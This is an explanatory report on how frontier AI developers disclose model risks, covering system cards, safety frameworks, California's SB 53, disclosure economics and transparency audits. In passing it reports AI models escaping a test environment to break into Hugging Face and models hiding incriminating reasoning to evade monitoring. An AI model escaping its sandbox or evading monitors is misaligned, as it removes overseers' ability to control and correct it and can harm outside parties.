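# AI companies' disclosure of model risks: whether delay leads to a public trust crisis, and what disclosure frameworks exist or are proposed

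## What AI companies tell the public about risk, and what a trust crisis would be

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence models, called frontier models. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it stays within the limits its developers set, and whether users can trick it into ignoring those limits. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the companies, which also largely choose when to publish them.

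Disclosure is a developer's release of specific information about a model's risks, tests, safeguards or incidents, to the public or to an authority. It is one means to transparency, which is the degree to which outsiders can learn what they need to judge a developer's conduct. A common worry is that AI companies disclose too little, too late, and that this will lead to a crisis of public trust. Whether late and limited disclosure would lead to such a crisis is an open question.

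Disclosure is a recent practice. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model carry a short standard description. In 2023 leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" (quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*). That September Anthropic published the first policy on what it would do if its models became dangerous. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 sixteen companies committed to testing for severe risks and reducing them; three already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Binding rules came next. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI put duties on the developers that sign it, and on 29 September 2025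 California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

### The documents

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card of one or two pages, with nine sections ranging from the model's intended uses to caveats. Its main purpose was to show whether a model made more errors for some groups of people than for others. Their two worked examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

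The system card, the report a developer now publishes with a frontier model, grew out of that format and covers more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September 2026, covers training data, the company's internal use of the model, resistance to users who try to defeat its safeguards, and alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend. The assessment of the most dangerous capabilities begins only on page 71. Some of the findings are unflattering. OpenAI reported that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on the company's own scale, and that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it was less likely to put incriminating information into the written reasoning it produces before an answer. A system card can also change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a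 health test because it had run the test with a wrong configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also published on 22 September, covers similar ground and also reports an unflattering result, that in one set of security tests the new model refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model card, which describes only the model, from the system card, which also describes the product around it. Companies are less strict about the names. Google publishes "model cards" and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which have much the same function. Here, "system card" refers to all of these documents.

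A system card reports on one model at one time, while a frontier safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do when a model has them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) finds that each framework contains capability thresholds, a commitment to test whether a model has crossed one, and the consequence if it has. For example, OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cyber capability. The company judged that Astra met it, and the framework then called for safeguards even on use inside the company.

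Zhu counts twelve developers that have published such a framework. Each company writes its own and can revise it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since 2023. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions often omit substantive changes, so readers may have to compare two long texts line by line to learn what a company has promised this year.

Anthropic also publishes a periodic report on the risks of its models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, in a series of numbered claims, that the danger from these models is low or likely to be contained. It also includes notes on unreleased models and on what the company redacts.

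An incident report describes something that has gone wrong. The developer normally writes it, because it holds the logs. A useful report gives the date, what the system did, whom it affected, why the safeguards failed and what the developer has changed since. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A breakout is an event like this one, in which an AI agent under test or in training reaches outside systems it was not meant to reach.

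For incidents, the timing of disclosure matters as much as the content. The disclosure lag is the time from an event, or from the developer's discovery of it, until the affected party, an authority or the public learns of it. One incident can therefore have several lags. A developer might warn the company it harmed within a day, notify a regulator within two weeks and tell the public after three months. If some people call that disclosure "prompt" and others call it "late", they may be measuring different lags.

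### Who can check them

Readers of a system card can dispute what its scores mean, but they can't see tests that the company ran and left out. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through OpenAI's November 2026 card section by section, using the results OpenAI chose to publish. He credited the company with admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and objected that it seemed to have no plan for the model's growing ability to evade monitoring.

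The central complaint of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test and rarely lets an outsider establish whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some outside bodies get more access. The Astra card, for example, has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. But companies usually grant this access under individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can substantially influence what the outsiders examine, when they examine it, and how much of it is published.

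A third-party audit would go further, because a body outside the company would assess its safety claims using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could give, and place the best current practice in AI at the lowest. Auditors could rule out that the company had materially deceived them only at the highest level. Nobody yet has the technical means to carry out an audit at that level, so readers of a system card must still largely take the developer's word.

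### Telling the public, telling a government, releasing the model

"Disclosure" often refers both to publishing information and to reporting it to the government, and California's SB 53 requires both. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists two main duties to publish. A developer must put its safety framework on its website and post a report before it makes a new frontier model available. The other two main duties are to send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of what the law calls "critical safety incidents". Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent. The public gets much less information. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that the office must issue annual anonymised reports, starting by January 2027.

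There are decent reasons for the split. A full account of how a model could help build a pathogen, or of how someone got past its safeguards, would help readers who want to do harm. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to redact or summarise its published results to protect safety or intellectual property. Protecting intellectual property is the more convenient reason for the company, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which reason is behind a redaction.

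Whether a company tells the public or only an agency also matters for trust. A notice that only an agency reads may greatly improve oversight, but it can't change public opinion until people learn about it, if they ever do. They might then be reassured that somebody competent knew, or angry that officials kept quiet too.

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run, test and modify the model. This openness is valuable, but it doesn't reveal which dangers the developer looked for or what it found. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that open developers are more transparent on average than closed ones, but warns against relying on that average. IBM and AI21 Labs disclose a lot, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers,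 are "quite opaque".

People who build on open models still have to ask for information about how those models were trained. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a template "safety card" on which the developer would state which earlier model the new one derives from, what safety training it received, whether another AI supplied the feedback in that training, and how much of the feedback a human verified. Even months of testing an open model's behaviour may not reveal most of this.

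### Trust, trustworthiness and crisis

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a company, while trustworthiness is whether the company deserves that trust. People can trust a careless company that has been lucky, or distrust a careful one because they dislike its founder or fear for their jobs.

Advocates of disclosure tend to say it will increase trust. In a press release quoted by Morrison Foerster (2025), California's governor said that SB 53 "builds public trust". *Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site that presents Anthropic's approach to transparency, lists public trust among the benefits but does not measure it. Brundage and colleagues instead aim for "well-calibrated trust", which rises and falls with the evidence. The two aims can conflict. Someone who learns from OpenAI that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors may well trust OpenAI less, and that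 could be the right response. If the goal is calibrated trust, delaying disclosure may do harm even when it keeps trust high.

"Trust crisis" is a looser term, and people use it for anything from a week of bad headlines to the collapse of an industry. Four observable signs make it specific enough to use.

- Size. The fall in trust has to be large. Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about four percentage points through sampling alone, so a drop of that order shows very little.
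- Spread. Trust falls across the industry, including companies that had no part in the event. If customers leave one developer for its rival, the market has punished a company, and trust in AI companies generally may be intact.
- Duration. The loss outlasts the news. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but a fall that has reversed within a few months is a scandal that passed.
- Changed behaviour. Users leave, businesses cancel or rewrite contracts, governments impose rules they would otherwise not have imposed. Many people tell pollsters that they distrust a product and go on using it every day.

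The test is deliberately demanding, since all four have to be present. In November 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* says that members of Congress called for oversight and that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in premarket trading the same day. This evidence doesn't establish a trust crisis, though it resembles the start of one. The members of Congress had only called for action, share prices move for many reasons, and one day's reaction can't show how many people changed their minds or for how long.

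### The claim in four links

The claim that delayed disclosure leads to a trust crisis consists of four linked claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Companies disclose late or partially. Audits of company documents bear on this, as do timelines that set the date of an incident beside the date of its disclosure. Examples are easy to find: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results, as Transformer noted. How typical they are is a matter for systematic counts.
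2. The public notices. Surveys can ask people what they have heard, and news coverage gives a rougher guide. Few people read system cards, and *Building trust in AI* concedes that standard model cards often fail to get the key information across to non-specialists. Any effect on the wider public therefore has to travel through journalists, politicians and campaigners.
3. The delay lowers trust beyond what the danger itself would. Experiments suit this best, because a researcher can describe the same incident to two groups and vary only how soon the company owned up. Natural experiments, which use a real change such as a new law in some places and not in others, can help where laboratory studies seem artificial.
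4. The loss becomes a crisis. No experiment can produce a crisis, so the evidence here comes from industries that concealed risks in the past, from surveys repeated over years, and from what customers and governments went on to do.

People most often skip the third link. Suppose, with invented figures, that trust in a company stands at 50 before an incident. It would fall to 42 if people heard of the incident at once, but it falls to 35 because they hear late. The incident then accounts for eight points of the drop and the delay for seven. A pollster who surveys people before the incident and after the late disclosure can measure the total drop but can't divide it between the two causes, because nobody observes how far trust would have fallen in the same case with prompt disclosure. If trust would have fallen to 36, the delay would account for only one point.

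Selection bias is also a problem, because researchers can study only the delays that came to light, some of them because a journalist or an employee exposed them. Exposure by someone else may damage a company more than its own late admission would, and concealment that nobody discovers doesn't reduce trust in the company, even if it should. Low trust in a poll is by itself weak evidence for any of the four links, since people may distrust AI companies over jobs, copyright or electricity bills without having heard of a late system card.

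## Arguments that late or partial disclosure destroys trust, and arguments that it does not

An old argument in economics is that a company gains nothing by hiding bad news, because buyers will assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet, but this depends on conditions that the AI industry mostly doesn't meet. If the argument did apply to AI, delaying disclosure would be pointless and a trust crisis unlikely, because the public would already have assumed the worst.

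### Why silence should count as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or the law forbids it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts. The salesman then does best by revealing everything.

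In a simple example, five developers have models with different safety levels, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each developer knows its own level, can prove it for free, and wants customers to rate it as highly as possible. Customers know there is one developer at each level, but not which developer is at which level. While all five stay silent, customers treat each as a 3, the average.

1. The developer at level 5 loses by passing for a 3, so it publishes its proof.
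2. The four silent developers now average 2.5, so the one at level 4 publishes.
3. The three that remain average 2, so the one at level 3 publishes.
4. The last two average 1.5, so the one at level 2 publishes.
5. Only the developer at level 1 is still silent, and customers know exactly what its silence means.

Economists call this process unravelling. Where it works, the public already trusts a silent company as little as the company deserves, so late disclosure can't shock anyone. Delay can cause a trust crisis only where unravelling fails, and the public gives silent companies the benefit of the doubt and later finds out that it was wrong.

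### Where the argument fails for AI

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result and note that it could fail if any one of them is violated. Several of these assumptions don't hold for frontier AI.

Claims about AI safety are hard to verify. Milgrom's model assumes that the salesman can't lie, but an AI developer can leave out a test, and outsiders can seldom repeat the ones it reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies often say which safeguards they use but not how well they work, and that no company disclosed mitigations an outsider could reproduce. If a developer at level 2 can publish a report that looks like one from a developer at level 4, the better developer gains little by publishing.

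Developers also don't fully know their own risks. They learn about dangers from the tests they think to run, and OpenAI presumably didn't know in June 2026 that its models would escape a test environment in July. A developer may therefore be silent because it has found nothing to report, which makes it harder to identify one that is withholding bad news. A duty to publish could also lead developers to test less. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a seller who must publish every finding investigates less, as a drug company might limit its studies of side effects.

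Now suppose that publishing itself reduces each of the five developers' payoffs by the equivalent of 1.2 safety levels. The developer at level 5 still publishes, because it nets 3.8 rather than the 3 it would get by staying silent. The developer at level 4 then publishes too, netting 2.8 rather than 2.5. The developer at level 3 would net 1.8 by publishing but can get 2 by staying silent, so disclosure stops there. Customers then treat all three silent developers as level 2, which overrates the least safe of them and underrates the safest.

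AI developers face such costs. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that people may read a documented risk as negligence, which exposes the developer to lawsuits and bad publicity. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what would protect a developer that disclosed a danger before it had a fix, and suggested that without legal protection developers may have strong reasons to suppress the information. Outsiders don't know how large these costs are for a given company, so when it stays silent they can't tell whether its model is bad or disclosure would be too costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that this uncertainty can lead companies to disclose unfavourable news regularly. An unflattering system card is therefore weak evidence that a developer is unusually honest.

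It also isn't always clear which news is bad. By reporting that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability, OpenAI both warned the public and told customers that the model was very powerful. Developers have a commercial reason to publish such results, and the transparency index found that they disclose less about risks than about capabilities.

Unravelling also requires an audience that notices what is missing. Dranove and Jin suggest that hospitals can withhold their quality scores because patients stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average. Restaurants usually withheld their hygiene reports until regulators made them publish. An ordinary chatbot user is even less likely to notice that a system card has no section on, say, biological weapons.

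Finally, every company in an industry can have a reason not to disclose a risk, because demand falls for all of their products if people learn that every version is dangerous. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own cigarettes were less harmful than its rivals'. The AI developer with the best safeguards is in a similar position, because it can't prove that its model is the least likely to help someone build a pathogen without telling customers that such models might do so.

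In an interview broadcast on 13 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Infobae's fuller account, *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), reports him adding that the aim was to present AI as positively as possible, and that too much of the industry had done this but Anthropic never had. Because he was accusing competitors, his statement is weaker evidence than an admission about his own company would be.

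The best available data also suggest that unravelling isn't happening. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in their securities filings. If investors treated silence as bad news, one company's disclosure of a type of risk should push others to follow. Instead, companies began disclosing types of risk together after the release of ChatGPT. In 1,049 cases the company had not disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident, and it did so afterwards in only 9% of them. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). These figures don't directly measure how candid frontier developers are with the public, because the filings are meant for investors and many of the companies only used AI that others had built. They fit better with the account in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for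 Lemons?* (2026), which compares AI sellers to food makers under voluntary labelling, where makers of good products disclose but makers of bad ones often don't.

### Why one late disclosure can cost so much

The psychologist Paul Slovic's research on nuclear power bears on how much trust a late disclosure destroys. He argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. In his research, negative events had a much larger effect than positive ones on how much trust people reported. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) describes conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

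A simple calculation with invented numbers shows that a perfectly rational observer could lose trust faster than she gains it. She starts out 80% sure that a firm is candid, and believes that candid firms disclose problems on time in 90% of cases and other firms in 30%. Then the firm discloses a problem late.

A candid firm is late 10% of the time, so the chance that the firm is candid and late is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. The chance that it is not candid and late is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. Her new belief that the firm is candid is 0.08 divided by the total of 0.22, or about 36%. Applying the same rule (Bayes' theorem) to later disclosures gives these results:

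| What the observer has seen | Belief that the firm is candid |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% |
| One late disclosure | 36% |
| Then one timely disclosure | 63% |
| Then a second timely disclosure | 84% |

A firm needs two timely disclosures to make up for one late one. Candid firms are rarely late, so a late disclosure is strong evidence that a firm isn't candid. A timely disclosure is weaker evidence of candor, because firms that aren't candid are also on time fairly often. One late disclosure divides the odds that the firm is candid by seven, while each timely one multiplies them by only three.

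The result depends heavily on what people expect. If the observer thought that candid firms disclosed on time only 60% of the time, perhaps because investigating an AI incident is slow, one late disclosure would reduce her belief that the company is candid from 80% to 70%. Under the original assumptions, but starting at 20%, her belief would fall to about 3%. That is a drop of 17 points instead of 44, because she had little trust to lose. So late disclosure does the most damage where trust is high and prompt disclosure is normal, and it is doubtful that either is true of AI.

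Later surveys support Slovic's asymmetry but also show that people's existing views matter. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food, in which negative events again affected trust more than positive ones did. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's existing trust in the nuclear industry or the food supply mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad. None of these surveys was about AI.

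### How distrust of one firm spreads to others

Whether one developer's late disclosure hurts the others depends on how similar people think the developers are. Suppose the observer in the example also rates a second firm, which has done nothing wrong, at 80%. If she thinks the two firms' candour is unrelated, the second firm's rating stays at 80%. If she thinks AI companies are either all candid or all not, it falls to 36%, as the first firm's did. If she considers both views equally likely, it falls to about 58%.

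Partial disclosure can therefore do harm even if it doesn't cause the first loss of trust, because it leaves people without the information they need to limit their distrust to the company that earned it. A careful developer then gets less reward for its care, because people judge it by the industry average. Economists call this a lemons problem. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, makes the related argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026) that voluntary commitments are not enough, and that independent oversight would help close the gap between what AI companies know and what everyone else does.

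### Transparency without trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that openness produces trust at all. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, she looked back on two decades in which British schools, hospitals and universities faced more and more audits, targets and league tables while reports of public mistrust grew. O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that if accountability and transparency were the remedy, "we should surely be seeing some results by now."

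She thought the new system gave people fresh reasons for suspicion. The published indicators measured what was easy to measure, and a school could improve its results by choosing an easier exam. The public then criticised professionals for chasing the targets the system had set. However many checks there are, somebody has to trust the checkers, because "all guarantees are incomplete". In *Trust and Transparency*, the fourth of the lectures, she argued that transparency can also create more ways to deceive the public.

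A company whose reputation depends on published test scores has a reason to choose tests that its models pass, which is a serious objection to judging developers by their system cards. A careful reader may learn little from additional scores.

The historical part of her argument is weaker, because nobody knows how much mistrust Britain would have had without the audits. Her examples are also mostly routine performance measures, which differ from a notice that a model has broken into another company's network. The fact that league tables can distort teaching does not show that prompt warnings would distort AI safety in a similar way.

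O'Neill also questioned whether there was a crisis of trust. People told pollsters that they distrusted water companies and surgeons, but they still drank the water and complained when their operations were late. She called this a "culture of suspicion". Her point supports counting changed behaviour among the signs of a trust crisis, but she added that behaviour is poor evidence when people have no choice. People can stop using a chatbot, so continued use is some evidence of trust. Their behaviour is weaker evidence when they can't opt out of a risk, such as an AI agent attacking their hospital's computers.

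Some critics of AI policy warn of "transparency washing", in which companies and governments pursue transparency instead of more substantial change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that transparency alone guarantees neither accountability nor redress, but argues that publishing information makes accountability much more likely because journalists, researchers, campaigners and governments can act on it. This argument concerns oversight, which could improve without the public trusting AI companies any more than before.

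### The view that candour is punished

Another objection is that companies that disclose more get worse headlines. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year, and one publishes all ten while the other publishes two. Someone who judges by the news would conclude that the first is five times as dangerous. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know how many incidents the second developer withheld.

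Several proposals for AI disclosure take seriously developers' fear that candor will reduce trust in them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which concerns models that companies use in-house, notes that developers may be reluctant to publish the results of attacks on their own safeguards if the safeguards were weak. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests removing the developer's name from some damaging reports before sharing them with other companies and experts, while letting suitable government bodies see the name. This fear doesn't prove that candid companies lose more trust.

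Even if late disclosure damages trust more than prompt disclosure, a company may still prefer to keep quiet. In the earlier invented example, trust fell by 8 points after prompt disclosure and by 15 after late disclosure. A company that stays silent loses the 15 points only if someone finds out. If the chance of exposure is below 8 in 15, or about 53%, it loses less trust on average by staying silent. The incentive to stay silent is stronger if some of the loss falls on its rivals. Prompt disclosure may therefore be best for the industry even when a particular developer would do better by staying silent at a particular time, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

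### Money, jobs, data centres and suspected capture

Perhaps people distrust AI companies for reasons that have little to do with disclosure. In September 2026, after several hacking incidents, four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in development. In the Axios article *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) explained why critics were suspicious of the idea. Anthropic was warning that its technology might destroy humanity while preparing to sell shares at an expected valuation of $2 trillion. Some organisations that might evaluate the companies employed their former staff. Business leaders who preferred cheaper open models feared new restrictions. Olson didn't list late disclosure as a cause, though he was writing mainly about investors, executives and officials.

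An essay in IPS Journal emphasises the wider public's concerns about jobs, surveillance, crime, and powerful people taking most of the benefits of AI. It also links attitudes to AI with confidence in government. Its comparison with genetically modified food fits poorly with the view that concealment explains distrust, because American confidence in the safety of that food fell while most scientists considered it safe. Its comparison with vaccines supports that view, because many vaccine sceptics believe that companies and regulators don't disclose side effects honestly. The essay is therefore only partly an alternative to the concealment explanation.

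Others think the companies' warnings about AI are self-serving. Olson reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly dismissed the push for oversight as "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. The investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei was sincere, but that his proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business.

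The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report, quotes critics with different complaints. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said the largest developers were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller ones. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of human extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, believes the danger is real but thinks the companies' talk dissipates the political will to address it. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

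The critics are mostly talking about general warnings. A company can issue many of these and still be slow to disclose a problem with its own model, so the complaints don't show that the timing of specific disclosures is unimportant. They do help explain why prompt disclosure may fail to gain trust. Suppose the observer in the earlier example comes to think that a firm that isn't candid would publish alarming findings on time in 90% of cases, just as a candid firm would, because alarm attracts investors or keeps out competitors. Neither a timely nor a late disclosure would then change her belief about whether the firm is candid.

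Other sources of distrust may also affect how people interpret a delay. They could see it as a competence failure (the company was too disorganised to report in time) or an integrity failure (it was dishonest). Someone who already suspects a company of trying to capture its regulators will probably see a three-month delay as dishonest, while someone who mainly objects to a data centre near their home may not care when the company published.

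## Audits of what AI companies publish

Anyone can read what AI companies publish, so whether they disclose too little is the easiest part of the claim to check. Several groups have checked systematically and found good evidence that disclosure is partial. Their evidence that it is late is much weaker, because most of them recorded what a company had published by a cut-off date but not when the company published it.

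### What companies leave out

The most detailed scoring exercise is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models as of May 2025. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as its training data, computing power and cost. Thirty cover the model and its release, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and whether the company reports misuse.

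A company gets a point if it has disclosed enough to answer the question, whatever the answer is. A company that publishes an alarming test result therefore gets the same point as one that publishes a reassuring result.

The team asked 23 companies to write reports on themselves, and seven did. It picked six others it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI, and compiled their reports from public documents. An AI agent helped with the search and found material the researchers had missed. Two researchers then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies saw their scores before publication and could object or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

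The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's result shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business, but IBM probably had less to lose by answering than some other companies. It sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and it put the cost of its model at about $10 million. Companies that spend far more to build the most capable model have more secrets to protect.

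Many of the 100 questions have little to do with risk, such as whether a company reports its water use or its organisation chart. Ten questions deal directly with risks and safeguards, and the ranking changes on those. IBM still leads, with 9 out of 10. Anthropic and OpenAI both score 7, though Anthropic scores 46 overall and OpenAI 35. Google scores 3, Meta scores 1, and xAI, Midjourney and Alibaba score 0. These ten questions are a better guide to candour about risk than the overall score, but ten yes-or-no answers are still a rough measure.

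One of the ten also comes closest to measuring delay. It records whether the developer tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did both, whereas 12 of the 13 companies published capability test results. The score doesn't distinguish companies that published risk results late from those that never published any.

Companies explained why they withheld some of the information. Anthropic gave the same answer to 27 questions, that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its 30 refusals. For instance, it argued that competitors and "bad actors" could combine figures on computing power with other details to work out how it builds its models. That argument would be weaker for withholding the results of risk tests, which several of its competitors publish.

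### Whether companies disclose less than they used to

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41. The three editions differ in almost everything that affects the score, so the fall does not necessarily mean that companies disclosed much less.

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the reports | Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | Original 100 | 37 |
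| 2024 | 14 | The companies | Original 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from letting the companies include information in their reports that they had never published before. In 2025 the team made several questions harder. A company used to get a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for.

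The set of companies also changed between the last two editions. The average for the nine companies in both fell by only five or six points, about a third of the drop in the overall average. Much of the rest comes from four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5.

Among the nine companies, Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, Meta's from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and now have the lowest. Even these comparisons reflect changes in the questions as well as changes in what the companies disclosed.

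Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are clearer evidence. In 2024 OpenAI got credit for describing in the GPT-4 system card how it detected, warned and banned people who broke its usage rules. The later o3 card contains far less on the subject. Meta described the categories of harmful behaviour it had considered for Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4. The researchers chose these cases as examples, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

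Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said it was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, released in December 2025 and published in an academic journal in 2026. The series shows no steady improvement, and it shows that some large companies disclose less than they did. It doesn't show how much less the industry as a whole discloses, and it ends just before California's law took effect.

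### Promises and plans

Audits can also compare what a company publishes with what it promised. Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House negotiated from 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests based on the original wording, then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of passing. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13%.

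A company could score low without breaking its word, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. It could keep the other seven and say nothing about them. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. A year later, the transparency index found that 8 of the 13 companies it assessed described such protections publicly, partly because its team had asked. Some of those companies may well have had the protections all along.

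High scores can also be misleading. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, largely because those that make no such models passed automatically. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they had joined the same government consortium. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they gave the government non-public information, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

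Much of the difficulty came from vague commitments, such as promises to "empower" safety teams and "protect children". Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as keeping them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the scores, compared with 89% agreement for the transparency index.

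Frontier safety frameworks are AI companies' own promises about how they will manage risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

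Those low scores are measured against a demanding standard. The researchers took their criteria from a proposal that adapts risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop them. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was also the proposal's lead author. A company that thinks AI needs a different approach could reasonably reject some of the criteria, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

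They also built a hypothetical framework from the best score that any of the twelve companies had achieved on each criterion. It scored 54%, three times the median, so a company could improve greatly just by copying its competitors. The gap was widest on governance, where the hypothetical framework scored 75% and the median was 20%.

The most important finding for disclosure is that the frameworks commit companies to very little. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Several judge their risks relative to what competitors have already released, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a rule. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on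 internal audit.

Outsiders who can see a model's test scores can tell whether a company kept a promise to pause at a specific score, but not whether it kept a promise to consider pausing when risk becomes severe. Vague frameworks therefore make it hard to prove that a company has behaved dishonestly, which may protect dishonest companies from accusations they deserve. They also leave an honest company unable to prove that it kept its word.

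### Why the rankings disagree

The most recent ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), relies more on judgement. The institute, a US think tank that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a company survey up to 3 June. A panel of seven academics and campaigners used this evidence to grade nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged the grades without publishing the individual ones.

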